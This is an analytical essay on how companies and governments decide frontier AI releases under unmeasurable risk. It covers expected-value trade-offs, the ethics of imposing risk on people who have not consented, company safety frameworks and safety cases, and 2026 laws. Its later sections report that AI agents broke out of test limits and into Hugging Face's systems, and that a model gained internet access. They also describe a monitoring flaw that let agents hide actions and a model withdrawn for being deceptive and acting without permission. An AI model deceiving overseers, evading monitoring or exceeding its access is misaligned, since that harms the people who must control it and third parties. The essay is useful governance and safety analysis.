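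But the government still needs probabilities to decide how much to spend. The measures save $750,000 for each attempted attack, so if they cost $50 million a year, they are worthwhile only if there are at least 67 attempted attacks a year. Spending on protection against one kind of attack can also leave less money for protection against another. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) may help with this choice, as it sets out a way to assess how vulnerable or resilient a society is to the risks of advanced AI.

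In Gans's model, if people learn from using AI and can stop using it, reducing the damage it might do also reduces the value of adopting it early to find out whether it is harmful. A government that invests heavily in resilience to such damage therefore has less need to hurry adoption in order to learn. But resilience also makes early adoption less harmful, which is a reason in favour of it.

### Harms that allow no second try

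A small release is a low-risk way to learn only if it can't do much harm. The plan to serve a tenth of customers was worth 8.9 because the loss was limited to 10. Suppose instead that a thief could copy the model's parameters during the first stage and cause the full loss of 100. The plan would then be worth 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × (−100) = −0.1, slightly less than never releasing the model. Releasing to everyone now would be much better, still worth 8, because it would carry the same risk but earn more in the first year. Waiting for laboratory research would be worth 9, but only if the research revealed the truth.

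A society also cannot count on harm spreading as slowly as useful products do. Even Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread gradually, acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that an attacker can skip the slow process of changing an organisation. They rely on defences against such attackers, but a recovery plan would not help after human extinction.

### Rivals who will not wait

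Competition may also make waiting less attractive to a company than to society. Suppose the board can learn the truth by waiting a year, but there is an even chance that a rival will release an equally risky model in the meantime and take all the customers. Waiting is now worth 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 0 = 4.5 to the company, less than the 8 it gets by releasing now. If the rival's model has the same benefits and risks for society as the company's, it is also worth 8 to society. Waiting is then worth 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 8 = 8.5 to society and remains the better plan. The company could have this reason to hurry even if it cared about all the harm its own model might do.

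The answer changes if the rival is careless. If its model had a 20 per cent chance of being harmful, releasing that model would be worth 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × (−100) = −4, and waiting would be worth only 2.5 to society. Early release by the more careful company would then be better than waiting, but only if it kept the rival's model off the market. If the rival would release its model anyway, releasing early would expose society to the risks of both models. A company that cites careless rivals as a reason to release early should therefore explain how its release will stop them.

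Countries may use the same argument to resist caution. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, replies that competition between nations is both a sprint to develop the most advanced systems and a marathon, in which each country accumulates the benefits of AI minus the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption. Suppose AI would add 10 per cent a year to the output of two countries with equal output, but accidents reduced annual growth by 3 percentage points in the first and 1 in the second. After 20 years, the second country's output would be about 45 per cent larger than the first's.

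Jackson's argument gives a country a selfish reason to invest in resilience, even if no other country does. It is less convincing as a reason to delay a release, because a country can strengthen its hospitals and power grids while its companies continue to race. It would also fail if the winner of the race gained an advantage so large that the others could never catch up.

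## Who may impose a risk that nobody can measure?

An expected-utility calculation adds up everyone's gains and losses as though they all belonged to one person. If a release is worth 8 in total, customers may gain 20 while other people, who may never have agreed to take part, lose 12.

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, gives an example of what the total leaves out. Gas is leaking in a chemical factory, and only one repairman can stop it. If the manager sends him in, he has a 90 per cent chance of dying. If the manager releases the gas into the open air, each of 10,000 neighbours has a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying. Sending the repairman therefore minimises expected deaths, at 0.9 rather than 10. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse because it would be unfair to the repairman. Many people would disagree, since ten expected deaths are a lot to accept for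 the sake of fairness. But most would think it matters whether the repairman volunteered, and that makes no difference to the total.

### Consent

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who asks his passengers whether he should jump a bridge that has begun to lift. The jump would save five minutes and carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. The passengers can say no. Häggström objects that AI companies are building systems that might kill everyone and have asked almost nobody whether they should.

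A rule that nobody may impose a risk without the consent of each person affected would stop far more than AI. Any resident of a town could forbid her neighbours to drive or burn coal, since both slightly raise her chance of dying. The rule could exempt small risks, but the philosopher Robert Nozick doubted that a theory of rights could determine how small. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) recounts his observation that a tradition that counts stealing a penny as a violation of rights has no lower limit for harm. A legislature could choose a limit, such as one in a million, but nobody could show whether the risk from a frontier AI system was above or below it.

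Other philosophers ask what people would agree to if they did not know their own place in society. John Harsanyi assumed they would have an equal chance of being anyone in it. If a fifth of the population were migrant workers, each person would assume a 20 per cent chance of being one. They would all choose the society with the highest expected utility. John Rawls assumed they would know no such probabilities and argued that they would use maximin, choosing the society whose worst position was least bad. What people would accept therefore depends on how they should choose when the odds are unknown, the same question the board could not settle.

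### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson starts from each person's right not to have others put her at risk, and asks when others may override it. A benefit to somebody else is not enough. But if every risk had to benefit the person who bears it, she could forbid strangers to drive past her house. His answer, first published in 2003, is that people can exchange risks. She accepts some danger from other people's cars, and they accept some from hers. The risks can be of different kinds. One person may live beside a factory whose product she never uses, while somebody far away breathes the fumes from making something she buys.

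An exchange can benefit everyone and still be unfair. Hansson imagines a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and lives only slightly better than it would outside society, while the other lives in safety. He therefore requires a system of risk-taking to be equitable and to benefit each person who bears its risks.

AI meets this standard only in part. Someone who occasionally gets a wrong answer from a chatbot also gets many right ones. A farmer who never uses AI, but loses power when criminals use it to attack the grid, may get little in return. A government could correct some of this imbalance through taxes and public services. But if nobody knows the odds of harm, nobody can tell whether the whole system works to the farmer's advantage. Cheaper medicines might make up for a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, but hardly anything would make up for a 1 in 100 chance.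 Even so, Hansson's criterion requires a company to explain why the farmer should bear the risk, not only why the risk is worth taking overall.

### Prospects beforehand and harm afterwards

Contractualists hold that people should act on principles that they can justify to each person affected. They compare individual complaints instead of adding them up, but they disagree about when to measure a complaint. Suppose an AI system would give a million patients faster treatment, and each would have a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying from one of its errors. On the *ex ante* view, a patient's complaint depends on her prospects beforehand. If faster treatment is worth more to her than avoiding such a small risk, she has no complaint. On the *ex post* view, it depends on the outcome. About ten patients will die, and each of them has a much stronger complaint than a patient who would only have waited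 longer without the system.

*The Luckless and the Doomed* argues that the ex post view is still defensible but acknowledges that it seems to prohibit many valuable activities, such as road building, which also kills somebody sooner or later. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that the rival ex ante view has consequences that contractualists would find very hard to accept. One difficulty is that the ex ante view gives the hospital a reason not to find out which ten patients will die. If it knew, it could not justify the system to them, although the number of deaths would be the same.

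Both views become harder to apply when nobody knows the odds. Suppose a patient would accept a risk of up to 1 in 10,000 for faster treatment, and the evidence is consistent with any risk from one in a million to 1 in 1,000. On the ex ante view, nobody can say whether she has a complaint. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes weighting complaints by objective risk, meaning the actual chance of harm, instead of the chance estimated from the available evidence. This would stop a company from weakening the complaints against it by staying ignorant, but nobody knows the actual chance in these cases.

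The ex post view seems more promising when a million patients share a risk, because somebody will almost certainly die. But a catastrophe may harm everyone or no one, so a contractualist must either ignore its probability and forbid anything that could conceivably cause one, or allow for its probability and again need to know the odds.

A company may not avoid the problem by paying for harm after it happens. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view cannot explain why society owes anything to the victims of useful but risky practices. Hansson also illustrates a practical obstacle to compensation with three chemicals that each cause five extra cancers among 1,000 people.

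| Chemical | Cases without it | Cases with it | What investigators can find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Almost none | 5 | Who the victims are |
| B | 10 | 15 | That there are victims, but not who they are |
| C | 100 | 105 | Neither, because chance alone could explain the rise |

Many social effects of AI resemble those of B or C. Payroll records show a shortfall in the hiring of young workers, but no applicant can prove that AI is the reason she wasn't hired. After human extinction, nobody would be left to compensate.

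### Reasons that others could accept

Under the principle of public justification, those who exercise power over people owe them reasons they could reasonably accept. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor base their objection to policies that rely on forecasts of extinction on this principle. A government that acts on a forecast must be able to explain it to the people it burdens, whereas someone who predicts the winner of a horse race need not explain the odds, because listeners can ignore them. Their example is a restriction on publishing models' parameters, which would require companies and users to give up a real benefit because of a speculative danger. Since no validated method supports the forecasts, they think the state cannot justify such a restriction.

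Narayanan and Kapoor do not object if companies use these forecasts in their own decisions. But releasing a frontier system is not a purely private decision if it could harm people who never bought it. A company's assurance that its model is safe enough is also a forecast, and reasonable people can reject it too. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it judged in its technical report that the model was "probably not yet capable" of spreading and gathering resources by itself, and called for further research. Häggström points out that the Manhattan Project scientists who judged it very unlikely that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere also called further work "highly desirable". Both judgements seem to have been right, but neither group asked the people who would have died if its judgement had been wrong.

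Häggström concludes that developers must show convincingly, before release, that the risk is small. He puts the present risk of extinction well into double-digit percentages. That estimate is as open to dispute as the ones Narayanan and Kapoor criticise, but his argument about the burden of proof does not depend on it.

Häggström also discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept in return for continued AI development. Aaronson's own figure is 2 per cent, because he hopes AI will save humanity from other dangers. That hope does not give other people a reason to accept the same risk. Häggström adds that the figure cannot apply to each release separately, since 35 releases at 2 per cent each would make extinction more likely than not.

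If people applied the principle strictly in both directions, the state could not restrict a model and the company could not release it. That would be as unworkable as giving everyone a veto. One option is to seek agreement on a procedure, since voters often accept a result they dislike. Häggström wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it, and says neither condition holds now. Even such an election would not give people in other countries a say.

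A more modest solution is to require stronger reasons for heavier burdens. People with very different forecasts can accept a duty to publish test results, but a ban needs much more support. Similarly, a company needs stronger reasons to publish a model's parameters than to offer a service it can withdraw.

### Arguing before calculating

In 2016 Hansson and the philosopher Gertrude Hirsch Hadorn presented an "argumentative approach" to decisions whose options or outcomes are not yet clear. Before calculating anything, decision-makers examine how the problem has been framed, when they need to decide, and which values conflict. Nordström applies the approach to AI in public services.

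If a ministry asks which "AI solution" its welfare offices should buy, it assumes that the offices have a problem and that AI will solve it. If it asked instead why claimants wait eight weeks for a decision, it might hire more staff. Nordström thinks technology companies have been allowed to frame AI policy around the idea that AI is necessary for growth and that regulation should only minimise the risks. Almost half the members of the European Union's expert group on AI, for example, came from industry. She contrasts this with genetically modified crops, which regulators treated much more cautiously despite their possible benefits. The contrast shows that framing can influence policy, but it doesn't show which frame is better.

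Nordström takes three strategies for timing decisions from Hirsch Hadorn. Officials can postpone a decision, make a provisional one and reconsider it later, or divide it into linked steps. In 2021 the European Parliament proposed postponement for facial recognition in public spaces, asking the European Commission to consider a moratorium until the technology met certain standards. Provisional decisions suit a fast-moving technology, but people may not commit themselves to a policy that could soon change. Nordström therefore recommends setting in advance the criteria for reopening a decision. She would also begin with rules for particular public uses instead of one comprehensive AI policy.

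Fourie (2025), in *Deciding How to Respond*, borrows Nordström's account of why AI is hard to regulate, but takes the method from a separate tradition in policy studies that also treats policymaking as argument. The framework, which focuses on benefits to society and complements risk assessments, has three stages:

1. Officials meet representatives of affected people, independent experts and the developers. They agree on who will take part, what counts as evidence and what to do if there is no consensus.
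2. A wider group, including affected people who answer an open invitation, discusses what the system would do to people's abilities and opportunities. Participants judge whether it would clearly help, clearly hinder or have mixed effects in areas such as health and education, and keep a log of the arguments.
3. The participants from the first stage apply the agreed rules and publish the decision, the reasons for it and any remaining disagreements.

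This process could give the losing side a reason to accept the result, because its objections are on record and the rules were set beforehand. But it cannot provide the missing probabilities, and an open invitation to take part tends to attract people with spare time and strong opinions.

### Who knows, and who has to trust

Some unfairness can be identified without knowing the odds. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, first sorts people by whether they bear a risk, benefit from it or decide about it, then looks for troubling combinations of these roles. In the board's case, the directors decide and their company profits, while people who never use the model bear some of the risk and decide nothing. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), in *Ethical risk for AI*, argue that people without a say depend on the decision-makers, and that this dependence amounts to domination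 unless the decision-makers meet their responsibilities towards them. A pedestrian who shares the road with a self-driving taxi, for example, depends on whoever decided to deploy it.

The developer usually knows the most about the model and gains the most from it. Hansson points out in the earlier paper that, for an outsider, the chance that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk, so it can be rational to worry more than they do. It is also hard to challenge a company that has not said how much risk it accepts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's safety framework a score of 8 per cent for defining its risk tolerance, because the framework described dangerous capabilities but set no explicit limit on the probability or severity of harm. Outside audits can reduce the need for trust, but an auditor cannot decide for the public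 how much risk is acceptable.

### Asking the public

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses a nationally representative American survey from 2023, which covered how risky people thought advanced AI was, how much they trusted companies, governments and AI systems, and which forms of regulation they supported. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) describes a survey of 960 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They read scenarios based on real incidents and said who should address the risks. Its results suggest that people can be good at using AI but unaware of harmful ways in which companies develop it.

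*Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) comes closer to asking what risk is acceptable. Respondents read a scenario about using generative AI to resolve legal conflicts and rated it on five-point scales. The average ratings were 3.02 for the severity of the risks, 3.62 for their magnitude (how many people they would affect), and 3.68 for the plausibility of the scenario. Respondents then rated how acceptable the risk was for two types of legal task and explained the trade-offs behind their ratings.

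Such answers can show a court which uses of AI people find troubling, but they are a poor basis for setting a maximum chance of catastrophe, because answers about tiny probabilities can change enormously with the wording of the question. A citizens' assembly, whose randomly chosen members hear evidence before they vote, could produce more considered answers. But even if 70 per cent of its members accepted a risk, the other 30 per cent would not have consented to it.

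### The case for leaving it to experts

Public ignorance is one reason to let experts or companies decide. A vote cannot establish whether a model can help someone make a virus, and a long consultation may end after the model is out of date. Experts can also correct their own mistakes. The engineers who developed car airbags tested them on dummies of many sizes, including ones representing infants and pregnant women. The airbags still caused many injuries, mostly minor, but the engineers greatly reduced these by studying real accidents, and a citizens' assembly would probably not have done better.

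Oldenburg and Papyshev discuss a manifesto in which the technology investor Marc Andreessen calls markets a "discovery machine" that serves people we do not know. They also note that some prominent writers who fear extinction want experts to govern AI, at the expense of wider democratic debate. Support for discretion therefore comes both from people who want to speed AI up and from people who want to control it.

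The argument is convincing for products whose faults mainly harm the people who buy them, since dissatisfied customers can leave and injured ones can sue. It is weaker when the harm falls on outsiders, who are not customers and so cannot take their business elsewhere, and weakest when a mistake would leave nobody alive to learn from it. Engineers can estimate a model's chance of failure better than the farmer can, but their training does not qualify them to decide how much danger he should accept from a product he does not use.

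## How do today's rules for frontier AI deal with uncertainty?

For now, the companies that build frontier systems mostly decide how much danger other people should accept. They follow rules they wrote themselves, which a few governments have begun to require them to publish and obey.

A company's safety framework is its published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. The company describes a dangerous capability, such as being able to help a novice make a known biological weapon. It then tests each new model for that capability. If a model has it, the company must not go further until it has added certain safeguards, such as filters that block answers about pathogens or better protection against theft of the model's parameters.

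Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, the company must also sufficiently minimize those risks during development, even if it never plans to release the model. Staff write one report on what the model can do and another on how well the safeguards work, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. A group of senior staff reads both, judges how much risk remains and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them.

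METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares three early frameworks, all of which included conditions for halting development or release if the safeguards were inadequate. But Ziosi and colleagues point out that companies use their thresholds differently. Some stop a release when it reaches a threshold, while others set a series of thresholds that require increasingly strong safeguards.

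### When tests cannot rule out a danger

Frameworks were easy to apply while models were clearly too weak to be dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than its earlier models had. Anthropic had not established that the model could seriously help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, but after testing it could no longer rule this out. In July OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent, which can use a web browser and other tools, as High in biology without definite evidence that it had reached that threshold. By December, as Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI*, the company was assuming that new models could pose a high risk.

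OpenAI applied the same reasoning to its upper threshold in August 2026, when it decided that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra might have Critical abilities in cyberattack. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company applied its strictest controls to the model and paused many of the projects that used it. In September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and began to release Astra, but gave only a small group of testers access to its full cyber abilities.

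Suppose a company tests 100 models and gets ambiguous results for 60, and 6 of those 60 models are dangerous. If it adds safeguards only when it has proof of danger, it leaves those 6 unguarded. If it adds them whenever it cannot rule out danger, it guards all 6 but also burdens 54 harmless models. By the reasoning about errors described earlier, the second policy is better if leaving one dangerous model unguarded is worse than adding safeguards to nine harmless ones.

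No test can strictly rule anything out, however, so a company still has to decide when it is sure enough. The rule is also easier to follow when the safeguards demand little of the company. A company can still sell a model that reaches the High threshold once it has added filters and better security. Doubt about whether a model reaches the Critical threshold can hold up development itself, which gives a company a strong reason to conclude that it has ruled the danger out. OpenAI did not conclude that about Astra, although it began releasing the model less than four weeks after saying that the model might reach the Critical threshold.

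### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not provide the safeguards its policy required. It removed that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, and said it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. It committed instead to publishing its safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

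Anthropic's first main reason was that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. Its second was that the thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected, because it could be impossible to show whether a model close to a threshold had crossed it.

The first reason is that rivals will not wait, and it works only if the careful company's progress makes the others safer or slows them down. The second is a fair criticism of thresholds, but it doesn't support less caution. In May 2025 Anthropic had treated the same kind of ambiguity as a reason to add safeguards.

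### How much risk is acceptable?

Frameworks seldom state how much risk a company will accept. OpenAI's standard is that risks be "sufficiently minimized". *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of three companies' frameworks, quotes a requirement that Anthropic explain how it has reduced the risks from misaligned models "to acceptable levels". An outsider cannot tell from either phrase whether a 1 per cent chance of disaster would be too high.

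Most companies set thresholds for capability rather than risk. The difference matters because a model that can write attack software is much less dangerous when only 100 vetted security researchers can use it than when the public can. Ziosi and colleagues note that in aviation, a regulator rather than the manufacturers sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

The European Union's Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act, requires them to add a safety margin. Suppose a company plans to restrict any model that can complete half the steps of a simulated attack. If better tools might raise a model's score by 15 percentage points after release, the company should restrict the model at 35 per cent instead of 50. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the margin should cover such improvements, and also allow for tests that fail to bring out a model's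 full ability and safeguards that users get around. They find that developers often leave the margin out.

Companies also tend to judge each danger separately, although several small risks can add up to a large one. Risk managers in other industries sometimes accept a new risk if they have reduced another by at least as much. Ziosi and colleagues find little research on whether such methods suit AI, where companies would have to compare harms as different as a cyberattack and a loss of privacy.

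### The decisions of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta acted outside the limits of their tests. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic then decided several times to slow down.

| Month | Decision | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI pauses part of its training for two weeks and holds back its largest planned run until late in the month | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra might be Critical |
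| September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models until 1 October | A research model gained limited internet access |
| September | OpenAI cancels the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in tests of the model's behaviour |
| November | Anthropic delays the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks | A wish to improve security and alignment, not an incident |

During its September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Waiting is worthwhile because it allows this kind of learning. The tests are good evidence about the flaws that those agents could find, but a more capable model might find others. METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, separately reported weaknesses from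 a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

GPT-6.1 Astra was a simpler case, because the tests had found a problem. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and more inclined to push ahead without asking the user's permission. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, described the cancellation as a normal business decision, since users would not have liked the model. The decision is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with a possibly dangerous model that customers wanted.

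Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would extend its delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). He did not give a test that outsiders could use to tell whether the condition had been met.

OpenAI also introduced a rule for deciding quickly whether to pause suspicious activity. Its monitoring software passes such activity to automated investigators, and the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If an alert points to a breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is false. If they cannot, the company expects them to pause the activity, Help Net Security reports. The rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, but an agent could still act for about an hour before anyone stopped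 it. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

The monitoring depends partly on reading the text in which a model reasons before it acts. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged in September that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed warned its board that this text might become unreadable to human supervisors. The company said it dismissed them for sharing sensitive information without following proper procedures. A research manager at OpenAI told colleagues that he fully agreed with the researchers' recommendations.

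David Robinson, who helped write the Preparedness Framework and has since left OpenAI, made a broader criticism. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* reports his view that "iterative deployment", in which a company releases a system and strengthens the safeguards as problems appear, is no longer enough. He wants AI companies to plan as carefully as operators of nuclear power plants do. OpenAI replied that it does pause training and hold back models when necessary. Robinson's criticism is strongest for harms that a company cannot reverse.

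### Calls to slow down

On 12 September Amodei proposed that the industry slow development of the most advanced models. Altman and Elon Musk supported him. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued for continued rapid development, and that President Trump dismissed warnings that AI threatens humanity's existence. Trump has also argued that strict rules could help China catch up. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

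OpenAI had said that month that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing at full speed for much longer. A company can believe this and still continue, because it alone would lose out if it stopped.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) sets out five principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess risks before training or deploying powerful models. Government-approved testers could block unsafe models. Independent evaluators would work inside companies with much the same access as employees. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successor. A company could not train or deploy more capable models unless its safeguards had improved to match.

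If each model took 60 days to train and could help with the next one immediately, a company could produce about six generations a year. A 90-day waiting period would reduce this to between two and three. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Anthropic plans a trial wait of only 14 days. That would still allow about five generations a year. The rule would give people more time to find faults in each model, but a company could make up some of the lost speed by making a larger improvement with each one.

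OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours later. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) explains that companies would agree on limits on AI systems' abilities and have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before exceeding each limit. OpenAI suggests basing the limits on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10, and a lower perplexity means better predictions.

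The rules could use perplexity as a numerical measure, but it measures ability at one task rather than danger. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. The proposal does not settle who would enforce the limits.

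Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further, with a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Amodei rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might get ahead and because he thinks companies can build AI safely. He also objects to treating the odds of disaster as fixed, since the risk depends on what developers and governments do. This is a good reason to compare policies instead of asking for one overall probability, but it does not show that any available policy reduces the risk enough.

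### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to safety-critical industries. If the board wanted to sell its model to hospitals, its main claim might be that the model will not cause a serious medication accident. It could support this by claiming that the model rarely gives a wrong dose, that a pharmacist will catch most wrong doses, and that the company can withdraw the model within an hour. Each claim needs its own evidence, so a critic can see which one to challenge.

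Under a rule based on a capability threshold, a company can proceed if its tests find nothing alarming, whereas a safety case must give a positive reason to think the system is safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents them as one way for developers to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have used safety cases for particular risks.

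On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from graded attempts at tasks. The guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the release of a model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before employees could use a model from research, and another before its release to customers. This extends staged release to use inside the company, before any customer sees the model.

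The argument in a safety case may be wrong, and several of OpenAI's guidelines address this. Staff would record their dissent as a "pre-mortem", in which they imagine that the training run has gone badly and explain why. The developer would list the remaining risks. Several senior managers would review the case, and IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that each would have a veto. If nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

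Reviewers help most when they do not all overlook the same things. Suppose a safety case depends on five steps, each with an independent 98 per cent chance of being sound. The chance that at least one is flawed is:

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10 per cent

Three reviewers read the case. Each has a one-in-three chance of noticing a flaw and never objects to a sound argument. If none of them objects, the chance of a flaw falls to about 3 per cent if they work independently, but only to about 7 per cent if they have identical blind spots, so that they all notice a flaw or all miss it.

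OpenAI suggests the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist as reviewers. They have different jobs but work for the same company and share many of its assumptions. OpenAI would also hold the managers in charge of a run accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews. This gives them a reason to take safety seriously, but possibly also to play down doubts.

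A list of remaining risks cannot include those nobody has thought of, and thezvi worries about relying on such lists. Ziosi and colleagues similarly warn that safety cases may create a false sense of safety, because engineers designed them for mature technologies whose hazards they understood fairly well. For a frontier system, a safety case is therefore more useful for exposing weak arguments than for certifying that the system is safe.

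### Letting outsiders in

An outside evaluator can reduce what Hansson called uncertainty of reliance, the doubt about whether to trust someone else's information. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the terms. Apollo is sending six people for four months to test four claims:

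1. Training did not reward models for secretly working against their developer.
2. Demanding tests do not provoke such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it while employees were using them.
4. Monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims support one another. If the third rests on monitoring records, for example, it is only as reliable as the fourth.

Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not answer. OpenAI may remove confidential information from them, but it may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns in conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. thezvi thinks the evaluators are good and their work is valuable, but that the arrangement falls short of Altman's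 promise in September to give evaluators the same access as employees.

Even a well-informed evaluator can only warn the public unless someone has the power to act on the warning. Under Amodei's proposal, government-approved testers could block a model. That power would give the testers much more influence and give companies more reason to lobby over who gets approved.

### What the laws require

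California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act place duties on the developers of the largest models, while the White House accord relies on promises.

| Rule | What triggers a duty | Who must show what | Uncertainty addressed | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Training that uses more than 10²⁵ calculations, or a decision by the European Commission | The developer must assess and reduce serious risks, and explain why it released the model | Mostly technical, with some social risks | Developers reassess their frameworks at least yearly |
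| SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ calculations; most duties also require annual revenue above $500 million | The developer must publish a framework and follow it; the state must prove a breach | Technical, mainly catastrophic incidents | Frameworks yearly; officials review the definitions yearly from 2027 |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much as in California | Much as in California, with faster reporting of incidents | Technical | A state office reports yearly |
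| White House accord | A company's signature | The company must set up internal controls and an external audit, with no legal penalty for failing | Risks from very advanced AI | An official chosen by the president oversees it |

These are mostly process rules in Casper and colleagues' sense, since they govern how developers assess and report risk and leave most decisions about release to them. But they place the burden of proof differently. The AI Act presumes that a model above the computing threshold poses systemic risk, and a developer that disagrees must provide the evidence. In California, a developer mainly has to keep its own published promises, so a company with a vague framework may find the law easier to obey than one with a precise framework. California does, however, also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

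No law in the table requires a company to get permission before every release. A regulator that thinks a model is dangerous must get its evidence from the company's reports, its own investigation or an incident.

The laws are also poorly suited to the incidents of 2026, many of which happened before release. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how the company meets the Californian and European rules, applies its assessments to released models. It extends them to models in internal use only in some cases, where the risk is that a model will evade oversight. California requires large developers to report on catastrophic risks from internal use, but this falls short of the review before training that Amodei and OpenAI now recommend. Ziosi and colleagues add that outsiders know far less about how companies decide to use models internally than about how they decide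 to release them.

Voluntary promises have a different weakness. Amodei welcomed the White House accord but pointed out that a single company could endanger the public by breaking its commitments. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027. OpenAI says shared standards could define what counts as high-quality evidence, which would make companies' claims easier to compare. The body would not, by itself, bind companies that didn't join.

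Courts can deal with some harms that rule-makers did not foresee. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for injuries even if they have followed every safety rule, since the rules may be incomplete. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until a third party approves its safeguards. Liability has the same limits as other compensation for harm, and it also depends on the company's ability to pay.

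### Are slow social effects covered?

Most of these rules are about sudden harm. OpenAI's framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that improve themselves. To be added to that list, a danger must be measurable and its harm must be instantaneous or impossible to remedy, among other criteria. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

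These definitions would leave out the fall in the hiring of young workers, even if AI had cost those workers far more than $1 billion in wages. There would be no single incident to report, and the loss would come from thousands of employers, each of whom might be using the model exactly as its developer intended.

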